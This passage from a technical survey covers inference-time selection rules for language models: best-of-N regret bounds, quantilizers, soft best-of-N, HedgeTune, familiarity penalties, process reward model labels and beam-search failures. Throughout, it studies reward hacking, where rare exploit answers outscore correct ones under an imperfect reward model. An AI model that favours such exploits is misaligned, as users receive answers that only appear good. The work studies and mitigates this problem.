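
To find that number, developers need to know how common correct answers and exploits are. They rarely know either, and both vary from prompt to prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for selection rules that do less damage when the number is wrong.

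### The regret of best-of-N

Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by its *regret*, which is how far the average true quality of its answers falls below that of an ideal generator. Their bound for best-of-N uses the coverage coefficient C and the guide's typical error ε on ordinary output. If scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most about

C/N + √N · ε,

leaving out constant factors and a logarithm.

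The term C/N shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the ideal generator's. The term √N · ε is the price of the guide's errors. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the winners is at most N · ε². Its square root, √N · ε, limits the average error. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are:

| N | C/N | √N · ε | Sum |
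|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are upper limits, and the regret with a particular guide may be much smaller. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret does grow in proportion to √N · ε, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, best-of-N has regret proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N, whereas the lower limit for any method is proportional to ε. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces this worst-case regret only by a factor of 100.

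They attribute this gap to the fact that N sets both how many answers the program can choose from and how far into the tail of the scores it can reach. A developer who wants more candidates therefore has to press harder on the reward model.

Best-of-N does better if the ideal generator never gives any answer far more often than the actual generator does. A small C doesn't guarantee this, because C is an average ratio and can be small even when the ratio for one rare answer is enormous. Suppose the ideal generator gives answer A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1% of the time, while the actual generator gives A half the time and B once in a million tries. C is then only about 3, but the ratio for B is 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the lower limit if the largest ratio replaces C. On problems where an answer is simply right or wrong, this replacement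 doesn't change the limit. The ideal generator can keep the actual one's correct answers in their original proportions, so every correct answer has the same ratio and the largest ratio equals C.

### Separating computation from pressure

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting β for the pressure. A smaller β means more pressure. The algorithm works as follows:

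1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off t at which the weights max(0, (score − t)/β) average 1 over the N answers.
3. Go through a batch of answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

In principle the algorithm draws a fresh batch for step 3, but Huang and colleagues reused the answers from step 1 in their experiments. If the algorithm accepts none of the batch, it returns one more sample from the generator.

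If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, then at β = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.6 and the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the top answer is three times as likely to be returned as the next one. At β = 0.4 the cut-off falls to 0.2, and the weights are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. At β = 0.05 only the top answer has any weight, as in best-of-N.

The algorithm multiplies each answer's probability by a weight. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can be much larger than 1/β, however many samples the algorithm draws. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to the intended distribution but doesn't make that distribution more extreme.

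The intended distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the *χ²-divergence*, which is half the average squared difference between these factors and 1. A KL penalty would allow much larger factors. At β = 0.05 they could reach e²⁰, or about 485 million, and rejection sampling from such a distribution could take a similar number of samples. With the χ² penalty, a small multiple of 20 samples is enough.

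Once N is larger than about 1/β times a logarithm, the regret is at most a constant times

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

A large β raises the middle term by making the search too conservative, while a small β raises the last term by exposing the search to the guide's errors. At β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C · ε, which matches the lower limit apart from a constant. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is about 0.03, compared with a best total of 0.19 for best-of-N. The comparison is rough because both figures leave out constants.

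Choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, which are usually unknown. The guarantee is also only a lower bound on quality, so if the algorithm starts out above it, extra samples may still lower quality down to that bound.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic algorithm on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models. With the smallest reward model and Phi-3-Mini as the generator, best-of-N with 8,192 samples lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each task but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They point out that all the tasks had right-or-wrong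 answers, and that their theory predicts a well-tuned best-of-N should do well on such tasks.

### A defence of best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the case against best-of-N depends on how one measures success. Block had also worked on Huang and colleagues' analysis.

Developers mostly train and evaluate reward models on comparisons, so no one observes a numerical true quality directly. Sriraman and Block therefore replace average true quality with the *win rate*, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the generator, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the guide's error by δ, the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it puts in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but doesn't change δ or the answer that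 best-of-N picks.

They also measure coverage differently. For a factor M, let E(M) be the part of the ideal generator's probability that remains out of reach if no answer may become more than M times as likely:

E(M) = Σ max(0, ideal(y) − M · actual(y)).

If the ideal generator gives an answer 50% of the time and the actual one gives it 1% of the time, that answer contributes 0.4 at M = 10 and 0 at M = 50.

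With L for log(1/δ), Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

N · δ · L + E(N/L).

They also prove that every selection method has cases in which its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · δ + E(M). The two expressions differ only by the logarithm L, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible in the worst case. The proof of the lower limit uses under-scoring, in which a small group of answers are better than their scores indicate and no method that uses only the scores can identify them.

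The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because δ can be small whether average quality is high or low. An exploit that accounts for one answer in a thousand adds at most about 0.002 to δ, however harmful it is, and a useless answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss in a comparison. The win rate is a reasonable measure for the style of a chatbot's answers, but average quality is more informative when a single bad answer can do great damage.

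A guarantee of being "close to the best possible" can also be weak. If a reward model misorders one pair in ten, the term N · δ · L is above 1 at five samples. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then allows any outcome.

Part of the original criticism also holds under the new measure, since too large an N still lowers the win rate and the right N still depends on unknown quantities. Sriraman and Block don't recommend the χ² method as a remedy, because they construct cases where its win-rate regret is worse than that of their own alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

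### Choosing at random from the top

Their alternative is to pick at random from the top 1/M of answers by score. With M = 50 and 1,000 samples, this means picking one of the top 20. Drawing more samples estimates the cut-off score more precisely but doesn't increase the pressure on the reward model. The win-rate regret is at most a constant times E(M) + M · δ + 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so a larger N can only improve the guarantee.

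Jessica Taylor had proposed the same rule for software agents about ten years earlier, under the name *quantilizer*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market. If its goal leaves out everything else people care about, the program may cause a market crash.

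A quantilizer with setting q ranks the possible actions by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the generator's relative probabilities. Let P(a) be the generator's probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and h(a) the harm that a does, which is never negative. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

average harm under Q = Σ Q(a) · h(a)

≤ Σ (P(a)/q) · h(a) = (average harm under P)/q.

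The bound holds even if we don't know which actions are harmful. Best-of-N has the same bound with N in place of 1/q. A rule that guarantees the bound for every possible kind of harm must keep each action's probability at or below 1/q times its original value, and no such rule achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer.

We can apply the rule to the earlier example of a rare exploit, where one answer in 1,000 outscores the rest but has a quality of −5. With enough samples to locate the cut-off precisely, the results are:

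| Share of answers kept (q) | Chance of an exploit | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 |
| 2.5% | 4% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5 |

The best q does slightly better than the best N, which gave 1.27. Drawing more samples doesn't lower any of these figures, whereas best-of-N falls to −2.3 at 1,000 samples. But a badly chosen q can do worse than a badly chosen N. At q = 0.1%, the top share is all exploits, so the quantilizer always returns an exploit.

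The harm bound allows up to 100 times the generator's average harm, which is unacceptable if that average is already considerable. This multiplier also compounds when a system makes several choices in a row. If a search takes the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of steps can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the generator alone.

### Soft best-of-N

A quantilizer treats all answers above its cut-off alike. *Soft best-of-N* gives every candidate some chance and favours those with higher scores. It draws N answers and returns answer i with probability

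exp(b · sᵢ) / Σ exp(b · sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the answer's score and b sets the pressure. At b = 0 the choice is random, and as b grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the top one wins 41% of the time at b = 2 and 86% at b = 10.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the generator is at most

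log [N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^−b)].

The divergence never exceeds b, however large N becomes. With b = 3 and a thousand samples, it is at most 2.98, compared with 5.91 for ordinary best-of-N. No answer can become more than e^b times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's argument about harm also applies, with e^b in place of 1/q.

Aminian and colleagues also explain why softer selection should help with a poor guide. Their regret analysis uses an average of the guide's squared errors that gives large errors more weight as b increases. At b = 0, it is the ordinary mean squared error. In the best-of-N limit, it is the largest squared error on any answer, which may be very large even if the guide is usually accurate. They conclude from their theory and experiments that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. With a good reward model, softening mostly gives up some of the benefit of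 selection.

### Finding the best setting with labelled answers

With all these rules, someone still has to set how hard the search presses on the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for setting this pressure, HedgeTune, which relies on a theorem about how quality changes with pressure.

Under the theorem, as the pressure increases, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Quality may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", even though it allows quality to rise throughout.

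As stated, the theorem applies to any true quality that is bounded and never negative, and this is too general. Suppose, for instance, that answers are good (quality 1) if their scores fall between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The average quality under best-of-N is then

0.7ᴺ − 0.4ᴺ + 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

It rises from 0.30 with one sample to 0.33 with two, falls to 0.02 with twenty, and climbs to 0.63 with a thousand, changing direction twice. The riddle in the experiments by Gao and colleagues showed a similar pattern, although its figures came from single winning answers. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest.

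HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both the guide's scores and measurements of true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles, written as u between 0 and 1, and estimates the true quality r(u) at each percentile. The average quality under best-of-N is

∫ r(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du,

and the method finds the N at which the slope of this expression is zero. To take an invented case, let r(u) = 2u − u¹⁰, so that quality rises over most of the range and falls near the top. The average quality is then 2N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10). It is 0.91 with one sample, peaks at 1.34 with six, and drops to 1.07 with a hundred.

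For soft best-of-N, the slope is zero when true quality and score percentile have zero covariance among the answers that the rule returns, so a higher score no longer goes with higher quality. A zero slope can also mark the lowest point of a curve that falls and then rises, or one of several peaks, so it helps to check the quality on both sides.

Measuring true quality is the main expense. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as judge for a one-time calibration. HedgeTune doesn't need the generator's probabilities, but it needs labels for the answers that most affect the result. At N = 1,000, these are mostly answers near the top 0.1% of scores, and a random set of 10,000 labelled answers contains only about ten from that group. The calibration may also become invalid if the generator, the guide or the mix of prompts changes.

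In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the guide wrong only about the top-scoring answers. When the errors affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best b achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N at around 50 samples and above. They also trained reward models with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judges, as in earlier experiments of this kind. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell. When the small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

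The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-N with a random number of samples (one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution). If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the result is almost the same as the ideal trade-off between average score and KL divergence, with a divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. Varying the average number of samples therefore takes little compute and previews what training with different KL penalties would aim for.

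### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

The rules so far limit how strongly the search favours high scores, whether or not the reward model is reliable on a particular answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it also holds back good answers that are only slightly unusual. Their method, *caution*, instead subtracts a larger penalty from an answer's score the more unfamiliar the answer appears.

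To measure unfamiliarity, Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity. Their training data are ordinary answers from the generator, and no one has to label them as right or wrong. The small network predicts well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on others, so its squared prediction error serves as the penalty. The program returns the answer with the highest value of

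score − w · prediction error,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Robotics and game-playing programs have long used a similar prediction error as a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, and caution reverses its sign.

Yu and colleagues used a generator with 3 billion parameters and trained the small network only on answers to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

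| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy there as improving steadily with N, but in their figures it falls 1.5 points from the peak.

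On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's scores are unreliable on problems much harder than its training problems. On BigBench-Hard it was worse than useless at N = 512, so almost any rule that ignored it would have helped. These results show that familiarity was a better guide than this reward model, but not that the penalty corrected the reward model's scores.

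In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's score ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, but adding the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The wrong solution lacked the final answer line that the prompt required, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar. The penalty might have missed a wrong solution in the usual format.

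Other tests on GSM8K support parts of the design. A moderately strong penalty worked best, though the exact strength mattered little. When the small network predicted the activity of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with caution's best of 81.0%. Larger prediction networks predicted more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also predicted well on unusual answers.

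Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-N in a simplified model where an answer's true quality is a linear function of its features. Under fairly strong conditions, the advantage grows at least as fast as √log N, and the chosen answer's quality approaches that of the best sample in relative terms. They present this as a proof of concept because real reward models don't meet the conditions.

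Caution reduces over-scoring but increases under-scoring. Suppose an ordinary answer has a score of 1 and no penalty, while an original and correct proof has a score of 3 and a penalty of 2.5. The program returns the ordinary answer, because the penalty lowers the proof's score to 0.5. That would be the right choice if the unusual answer were an exploit, but the program can't distinguish the proof from an exploit with the same score and penalty.

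This drawback is likely to be most serious on problems that the generator rarely solves. Correct answers to them may look unlike its usual output, and finding such answers is the main reason to draw many samples. The MATH-500 results are mildly reassuring, because the penalty helped even though accuracy was low. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers the penalty rejected, and familiar formatting may account for part of the gain. The drawback could be more serious in a step-by-step search, which would have to backtrack to recover an unfamiliar step that it had dropped.

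## Why can step-by-step scoring discard correct solutions?

A search that scores unfinished solutions uses its guide many times before it reaches an answer, and it can discard a correct solution in any round. If the guide has a 97% chance in each round of keeping at least one partial solution that can still succeed, the search will still have one 74% of the time after ten rounds, but only 40% of the time after thirty. How often a guide discards all such solutions depends partly on the labels it was trained on.

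### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, from 75,000 solutions to competition problems in MATH. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked every other step negative. Under these rules, a true statement can be labelled negative if it combines too much calculation in one step.

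The labellers stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. They saw the correct final answer, but no worked solution was shown, to avoid biasing them toward one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems.

For most of the project, the researchers chose solutions that the latest version of the PRM rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. This method finds over-scored steps efficiently, but it is less likely to find correct solutions that the PRM rates too low, since only about 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer.

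### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to label steps instead. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer writes eight continuations from the step, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise, so a step with three successes out of eight gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels and acknowledge that their definition of quality adds some noise.

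A human label mainly records whether a step is correct, while a sampled label records whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. Suppose a problem asks for the largest solution of (x − 2)² = 9, and a step concludes that x − 2 must be 3. That is false, because x − 2 could also be −3. But the step leads to the right answer, 5, so all eight continuations may succeed and the false step gets a perfect label. Conversely, a correct step that opens a difficult proof gets a poor label if the completer can't finish the proof.

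Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

Suppose a step is labelled correct when at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer, and each continuation has a 5% chance of doing so. The step is then labelled correct 34% of the time. A correct step on a hard problem would therefore be labelled wrong about two times in three, while a wrong step with the same chance of a lucky recovery would be labelled correct about one time in three. With 64 continuations, both steps are labelled correct about 96% of the time. The extra samples give a more accurate estimate of the chance of success, but they can't distinguish the two steps because that chance is the same for both.

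### What the labels do to the guide

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared PRMs trained on four sets of labels: two sets of sampled labels, a large language model's step-by-step verdicts, and Lightman and colleagues' human labels. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The third and fourth columns below are for olympiad-level problems. The ProcessBench score combines both kinds of accuracy over four sets of problems.

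| Source of labels | Training samples | First error found | Correct solution accepted | ProcessBench score | Accuracy in best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

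Of the two PRMs trained on sampled labels, the first accepts nearly everything, so its errors are mostly scores that are too high. The second flags an error in 59% of error-free solutions, so a search that relied on it would prune many correct solutions.

Best-of-8 sampling hides these differences. The PRM trained on human labels is the best at finding errors but comes third in best-of-8, and all four PRMs do worse than taking the most common answer, which is right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and that generators often reach a right answer through a wrong step, especially on harder problems. A PRM therefore loses best-of-8 accuracy when it correctly rejects such a solution. Among 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 1.2% and the one trained on human labels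 in 28.2%.

Four of the openly available process reward models (PRMs) examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs seem to score results more than reasoning. They may still work well for choosing among finished solutions, but a search that prunes early needs scores that flag errors before the final step.

The two meanings of a label also call for different ways of scoring a whole solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is correct. If each score is instead the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. A ten-step solution whose chance stays at 0.8 throughout should score 0.8, but the product is 0.11. In the Qwen team's tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled labels, and the product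 or the minimum worked better for the others.

If developers have to rely on continuations, Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting a step when any of the eight succeeds. Stricter thresholds gave worse PRMs, probably because they rejected more correct but difficult steps. Their main remedy is to keep a solution for training only if the continuations and the language-model judge agree on where the first error is. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods share. It may also remove many unusual solutions if the methods disagree mostly on those.

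Even an exact checker can produce wrong labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and testing whether Lean accepts the translation. One solution used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation cited the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept, so LeanPRM labelled the step as incorrect. Definitions of an error also differ. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

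### Step-level beam search

Step-level beam search has two settings, the number of candidates K and the number of survivors b. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes K versions of the first step.
2. The guide scores them, and the program keeps the best b.
3. The generator writes K/b versions of the next step for each survivor, which again makes K candidates.
4. The program repeats the selection until all b solutions are complete.

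If the search keeps only the two highest-scoring of eight partial solutions (K = 8, b = 2), it permanently discards the one ranked third, whereas AlphaZero's search can return to a move it has neglected.

A search can discard a correct partial solution because the guide scores it too low, or because the guide scores enough bad ones too high. The second risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one candidate in 64 can still succeed and scores 0.7, each of the others has a 5% chance of scoring higher, and the program keeps eight. With 64 candidates, the program keeps the good one 99% of the time. With 256, there are four good ones, but about 13 bad ones outscore them on average, and the chance of keeping any good one falls to 6%. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as one-round beam search, so the winner's curse can occur in every round of a longer search.

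Each selection determines which candidates the next round can contain, so the rounds are not independent, although the 97% example assumed they were. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies this dependence as the main obstacle to a theory of beam search. It analyses a version in which the generator's probabilities guide the steps and a reward model scores only finished responses.

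### Beam search against independent samples

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling, which never prunes. The experiments used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to generate solutions to the grade-school problems of GSM8K and to problems from MATH. Two models were tested as guides for the beam search. One was a value model, trained on complete solutions labelled by their final answers, that estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer. The other was a process reward model (PRM) trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

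Yu, Li and Wang compared the two methods at equal numbers of complete solutions. For beam search this number is b, and the generator wrote eight candidates for each survivor. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, averaged over three runs.

Beam search beat independent sampling on both GSM8K and MATH with one complete solution, but did worse with 32. On GSM8K, search guided by the PRM had a lead of more than 20 percentage points, which had disappeared by 16 solutions and became a deficit of about 5 points at 32. Search guided by the value model was about 10 points behind on GSM8K at 32 solutions, and on MATH independent sampling overtook it at four.

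The next table shows beam search's lead over independent sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left all problems of that level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
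| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, beam search lost far more on hard problems than on easy ones, although it is meant to help most where correct solutions are rare. Unfamiliar problems increased the value model's deficit by 6.5 points at level 4 and 8.9 at level 5. They increased the PRM's deficit, which was already much larger, by only 1 to 2 points. Yu, Li and Wang suspect that the PRM did worse than the value model because Math-Shepherd's labels are noisy and some are missing.

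They also kept b at 8 and increased the number of candidates. Coverage didn't improve and sometimes fell, as in the invented example with 256 candidates.

### Where the searches failed

Yu, Li and Wang examined why the value model's search failed when it used 64 candidates and kept eight. They called a partial solution *valid* if at least one of four continuations on GSM8K, or at least one of 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. They counted a failed search as a generation failure if the generator produced no valid candidate at some step, and as a selection failure if there were valid candidates but the value model discarded all of them.

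Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of the total, depending on the generator and the problems. They were most common at steps where few of the candidates were valid. In a separate test of the first step alone, raising the number of candidates to as many as 256 produced at least one valid first step for more problems, but the guides were hardly more likely to keep a valid one, and sometimes less likely.

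The 77–89% figure may overstate the share of failures the guide causes, because a candidate with very poor prospects can count as valid. On MATH, 64 candidates with 16 continuations each give 1,024 attempts. If every candidate had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the right answer, at least one would still count as valid 64% of the time, but keeping it would rarely have led to the right answer.

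To rely less on the guide, Yu, Li and Wang then chose the survivors at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance, as in soft best-of-N. This raised the chance that at least one valid candidate survived a round by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K, up to 6 on MATH and up to 12 on unfamiliar problems. On MATH, the scores hardly mattered at the best setting tested. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate scoring 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked at that setting as one scoring 0.

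The value model's ranking was therefore worse than an almost random choice at keeping a valid candidate. The test covered only single rounds, and one barely valid survivor was enough to pass, so it doesn't show that random selection is a good search method. Yu, Li and Wang also completed each candidate once and scored the finished solution with the same model. Using this score alone raised the survival rate by 2 to 6 points.

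### Coverage, computation and difficulty

Higher coverage helps most when an exact checker can pick out the correct solution. If an imperfect guide chooses among the 32 solutions instead, independent sampling can have much higher coverage than beam search but hardly better final answers.

Beam search also used more computation to produce the same number of complete solutions. It wrote eight candidates for each step it kept, or roughly eight times as much text per complete solution. Part of its advantage at one solution therefore comes from extra computation, and a fairer comparison there would be with about eight independent samples. At 32 solutions, beam search wrote about as much text as 256 independent samples would need, yet it solved fewer problems than 32 independent samples did.

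Snell, Lee and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on questions grouped by difficulty in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. They note that search can help on the harder questions. Yu, Li and Wang consider their own single-solution results consistent with this work, since beam search gained most on moderately difficult problems. When Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level, they nearly outperformed best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, at least at small budgets.

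These gains are compatible with the large deficits at 32 solutions. Best-of-N chooses one answer using an imperfect guide, so it loses some of the correct solutions that count toward coverage. The deficits also appeared only in larger searches.

The problem persists in more recent models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply for the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam size exceeded 2. Accuracy stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

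### How small errors accumulate

A guide can also spoil a long answer without ever making a large mistake. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a method that picks each next step at random, with a probability proportional to

(generator's probability of the step) × (guide's score for the longer partial answer).

The correct score for a partial answer is the average final reward the generator would get by continuing from it. If every score is correct, the method samples from the intended distribution. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the method returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator would produce them.

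In their example, the generator writes strings of the symbols a, b and c, each equally likely, and a string is right if it contains no c. A correct sampler would therefore use a and b equally often. But suppose the guide scores every partial string that ends in a 10% too high and all others correctly. The next symbol is then a with probability

1.1 / (1.1 + 1) = 52.4%.

In 100 steps, the method writes about 52.4 a's on average instead of 50. The standard deviation is 5, so the excess is about half a standard deviation and hard to notice. In 10,000 steps, the excess is 238 and the standard deviation is 50. The excess is then nearly five standard deviations, and the distribution of outputs barely overlaps with the correct one. This happens because the bias grows in proportion to the length of the string, while random variation grows only with its square root.

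The guide's error on any partial string is at most 10%, however long the string. But the method applies this error again at every a, so a string of 100 a's becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 13,800) times as likely as a string of 100 b's.

Such errors would cancel if the guide were *consistent*, meaning that its score for each partial answer equalled the average of its scores one step later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. An inflated score would then raise the chance of the step leading to that partial answer and lower the chance of each possible next step by the same factor. There is no particular reason to expect consistency from a network that learns each score separately.

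Rohatgi and colleagues also consider a guide whose scores arrive one step late. It gives every next step the same score, so the method samples from the generator as if there were no guide. A late score still shows whether the previous step was good, but that is useful only if the search can go back.

### Backtracking with VGB

The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, can erase steps as well as add them. At each partial answer it assigns weights to the possible moves:

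- Adding a step has a weight equal to the generator's probability of that step times the guide's score for the longer partial answer.
- Erasing the last step has a weight equal to the guide's score for the current partial answer.

Half the time VGB stays where it is, which the mathematics requires. Otherwise it picks a move at random in proportion to the weights.

In the three-symbol example, consider a partial string in the middle of the process that ends in b, with weights scaled so that its correct score is 1. Adding a has a weight of 0.55, adding b 0.50, adding c 0, and erasing the last symbol 1.00, so when VGB moves, it erases 48.8% of the time. If the string ends in a instead, the weight for erasing rises to 1.10 and VGB erases 51.2% of the time. The inflated score makes VGB more likely to add an a, but also more likely to erase it.

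Over a long run, these two effects cancel exactly. VGB adds any given step to a partial answer as often as it removes that step, at a rate proportional to the generator's probability of the longer answer times the guide's score for it. VGB can reach or leave a finished answer only by adding or removing its last step, so the time it spends there depends only on the generator's probability and the guide's score for that answer. If the final scores are exact, the finished answers have the correct distribution, whatever errors the guide makes in scoring partial answers.

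Those errors do affect how long this takes. If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct one, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of moves VGB needs is at most proportional to

H² · (1 + ε)⁴,

where H is the length of the answer, apart from logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer and need restarting, which raises the total to about H³, although a modified version needs only about H². With errors of 10%, the factor (1 + ε)⁴ is about 1.5. If a guide scores one good partial answer 50 times too low, it is 6.25 million. This is an upper limit and an actual run may be much faster, but the guarantee is of little use against the severe under-scoring that can make a beam search discard every valid path.

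A second theorem requires only that the scores be accurate on average over the partial answers an ideal generator would produce, and it doesn't assume exact final scores. Its guarantee is weaker. VGB gives most good answers a probability not too far below the ideal one, but the limit on the number of moves grows with H⁵. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the scores are only known to be accurate on the actual generator's ordinary output, yet developers usually train value functions on that output.

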